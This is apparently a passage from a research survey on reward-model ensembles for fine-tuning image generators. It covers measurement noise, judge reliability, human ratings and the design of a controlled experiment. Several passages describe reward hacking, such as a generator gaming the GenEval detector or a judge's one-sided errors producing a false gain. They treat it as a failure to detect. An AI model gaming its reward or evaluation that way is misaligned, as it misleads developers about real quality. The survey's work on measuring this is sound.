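| Metric | Used to select penalised images | Original generator | GARDO, GenEval run |
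|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetic | Yes | 5.07 | 5.09 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 22.40 | 22.34 |
| CLIPScore | No | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| HPSv3 | No | 9.70 | 9.27 |

Both metrics used to select images rose, while two of the other three fell. The GenEval reward also improves how well images match the prompt, which may explain the rise in CLIPScore and part of the rise in ImageReward. The table therefore does not prove that the overlap caused the difference.

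The diversity measure also overlaps with training. It averages the distances between all pairs of images, apparently in the same DINOv3 features that GARDO's diversity term uses. In the GenEval run, it rose from 21.84 to 24.95 with that term and ended at 19.98 without it. Measuring distances in another model's features would be a more independent check.

### Noise that looks like shared error

Estimating the members' errors requires a measure of true quality, and any such measure has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the yardstick looks exactly like an error shared by all members. Suppose the yardstick reports $\tilde q = q + \eta$, where $q$ is the true quality and the noise $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the members' errors. Leaving prompt offsets aside, the measured error of member $j$ is

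$$\tilde e_j = r_j - \tilde q = e_j - \eta$$

The same $-\eta$ enters every member's measured error, so averaging cannot remove it:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \tilde e_j\Big) = \text{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2$$

Disagreement does not change, because $\eta$ cancels from the differences between members.

The mean error of four members with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$ has a variance of 0.625. If $\tau^2 = 0.5$, the measured variance of the mean error is 1.125, and that of each member's error is 1.5. This makes the ensemble look less diverse than it is, with an effective number of members of 1.5/1.125, or 1.33, instead of the true 1.6.

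A second yardstick can correct this. If its noise $\eta_2$ is independent of the first yardstick's noise $\eta_1$ and of the members' errors, every unwanted term drops out of the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\ \bar e - \eta_2) = \text{Var}(\bar e)$$

Afrin and Shihab checked the formula on 200,000 simulated errors with a true variance of 0.625. As they increased the noise variance from 0 to 1, the estimate from one yardstick rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

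The correction fails if the yardsticks are not independent. The estimate is too high by the variance of any noise that two yardsticks share, and too low if they share an error with the members. Suppose half of each member's error variance in the example comes from a blind spot of CLIP that both yardsticks share. That part cancels from every measured error, so the estimated variance of the mean falls from 0.625 to 0.125 and the four members appear fully independent. Two held-out metrics built on CLIP could therefore hide the error that a developer is looking for.

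Real judges may be far from independent, or may not measure the same quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out text reward models, based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on answers from one small language model. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both models had measured the same quality with independent noise, the covariance of their scores would equal the variance of that quality, which cannot be negative. The correction's assumptions therefore look doubtful for the open-ended prompts.

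The measured regret also depended on the judge. On open-ended prompts, the ensemble's selections had an average regret of 4.0 under one judge and 7.3 under the other. On mathematics, the averages were 3.8 and 6.1.

Afrin and Shihab consider the correction most credible when the two measures work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. They validated it only in simulation. For image quality, the two measures could be two randomly chosen human raters. If the target is average human opinion, one rater's deviation from the average is independent of the other's.

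### Automatic scores and people after optimisation

A judge whose scores agree closely with people's on ordinary images may still become unreliable once a generator has trained against it. In *GenExam* (2025), a benchmark of exam-style drawing tasks from several disciplines, five experts scored 250 images from GPT-Image-1. GPT-5's scores correlated highly with theirs, while CLIPScore and VQAScore did not capture whether the images were correct. This supports using vision-language models as judges for such tasks, but the images did not come from a generator optimised against the judge.

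*Generation Navigator* (2026) uses the same vision-language judge in training and evaluation. The judge agreed with people on about 70 per cent of the pairs that had a clear winner. A judge with this level of accuracy can understate a real gain. If people prefer the fine-tuned generator's image in 60 per cent of pairs and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time whichever image is better, the measured win rate is only 54 per cent.

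The same rate of agreement can also create a false gain. Suppose people prefer each generator half the time, and the judge agrees with them on 80 per cent of the fine-tuned generator's wins but only 60 per cent of the original's. Overall agreement is again 70 per cent, but the fine-tuned generator's measured win rate is 60 per cent instead of 50. Reward hacking would produce this kind of one-sided error, so a study needs to measure agreement separately for each generator's wins.

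Object detectors have a related problem, because newer generators draw objects in ways that an old detector does not recognise. *EPIC* (2026), a method that guides generation without fine-tuning, produced 227 images that failed GenEval's automatic test. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84 per cent) to be correct. This check relied on another model, and it covered only failed images, so it does not show how many passing images were wrong. It suggests that a generator could raise its GenEval score by drawing objects in ways the detector recognises more easily, without becoming more accurate. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) found a substantial gap between human preference and scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, and reports those scores for reference only.

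Two papers from 2026 compare automatic scores with human judgements of fine-tuned generators. One of them, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), fine-tuned a video generator on feedback from a frozen vision-language model and compared it with the original. According to VideoReward, which was not used in training, the fine-tuned generator won 53.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 35.7 per cent. Sixteen annotators, who did not know which generator had made which clip, judged how well 600 pairs of clips matched their prompts. Their verdicts split into 29.0, 54.0 and 17.0 per cent, most plausibly wins, ties and losses. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned generator won 60 per cent of comparisons according to VideoReward and, on that reading, 63 per cent according to the annotators. Both favoured the fine-tuned generator overall, but VideoReward rated one clip higher in many pairs that the annotators considered equal.

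For images, *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared three ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Eight people who did not know which method had produced each image preferred the paper's own method 51.4 per cent of the time, and the other two 29.4 and 19.2 per cent. The paper concludes that its reward gains are not merely over-optimisation. However, these shares cover only the three fine-tuned generators, so they do not show whether any of them is better than the original model.

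Neither paper tested an ensemble. They show that automatic scores can agree with human judgments after fine-tuning, but not whether that agreement lasts longer with several reward models than with one.

### Sampling noise and diversity

Human ratings measure the intended target most directly, but small samples leave wide margins of error. Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge 60 sets of images in each comparison. If all 180 votes were independent, an even split would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the three annotators always agreed, there would be only 60 independent results, and the standard error would be 6.5 points. They found twice as many wins as losses, a gap large enough to distinguish from sampling error, but a difference of five points would not be.

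Automatic scores vary as well, because each prompt can produce many different images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that, with one image per prompt, a benchmark score has a standard error of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt reduces these errors to about 0.6 and 1.2. These errors reflect only differences in starting noise, and a new training run would add more variation.

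Kang and colleagues distinguish semantic collapse, where images lose their recognisable content, from diversity collapse, where they become alike, and the two need separate measures. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) measures diversity with LPIPS, a learned distance between images. It reports one average over all images and another over only images for the same prompt. A generator that makes a single fixed picture for each prompt can score well on the first average but scores zero on the second. Neither average distinguishes useful variety from random defects, so both need a quality measure alongside them.

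### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out what an ensemble itself contributes, an experiment could fine-tune the same generator against four reward signals, all based on the same human labels:

- one small reward model
- the mean of five such models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed
- the mean of five that differ only in their pretraining seed
- one larger model that needs as much computation as the five together

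Each reward signal needs to be tested with several KL penalties and at several training checkpoints. Averaging narrows the differences between scores, so at a fixed penalty an ensemble may keep the generator closer to its starting point and seem to resist hacking only because the generator is optimised less. Comparing generators at the same KL divergence removes this advantage.

Several training seeds are also necessary, as a small text experiment by Afrin and Shihab illustrates. They trained one language model on prompts that their reward models disagreed about and another on random prompts. In three pairs of runs, the first model scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069. An exact test that flips the signs of the differences gives a p-value of 0.25. This is the lowest possible with three pairs, because two of the eight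 sign patterns are this extreme. With six pairs, the lowest possible value is 2/64, or about 0.03. Adding test prompts does not make up for having too few seeds, because all the answers from one trained model depend on the same training run.

People would then compare the images, including some from late in training, without knowing their source. Detecting a 55 per cent win rate with 80 per cent power takes about 780 independent comparisons. The same ratings could test whether disagreement between the reward models rises with their error. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting the two against each other and looking for outputs with low disagreement and high error, where the models share a mistake.

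Testing every combination of the four signals, three penalties and six seeds requires 72 training runs. If each run takes four hours on eight H100 processors, as Jena and colleagues' runs did, the total is about 2,300 processor hours, not counting the training of the reward models.

The table compares six main studies with this design. A dash means the study's main text reports nothing for that column. None of the six focuses on comparing an ensemble with a single model of equal compute.

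| Study | Members differ in one respect | Optimisation strengths | Repeated seeds | Human ratings of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues (text) | Yes, fine-tuning seed | Best-of-n up to 12,500, several KL penalties | Reward models | No, a gold reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues (text) | Yes, pretraining or fine-tuning seed | Best-of-n and PPO | Reward models | No, two judge models |
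| Afrin and Shihab (text, audit of 31 ensembles) | No | Best-of-n from 2 to 32 | – | No, known answers |
| Kim and colleagues (images) | No | Best-of-n at 16, 64 and 256, two kinds of fine-tuning | – | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues (images) | No | Several points in training | – | – |
| He and colleagues (images) | No | Several KL penalties and training lengths | – | – |

The two studies with the cleanest ensembles have no human ratings of the results, and the one study with human ratings changed several things at once.

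Among the image experiments, the bootstrap version of BRAID comes closest to a controlled ensemble, because its four reward models share a design and are trained on different resamples of the data. But Uehara and colleagues did not test a larger single model. They also treated the LAION Aesthetic predictor's scores as the true quality of the images, so any error in those scores counted as quality.
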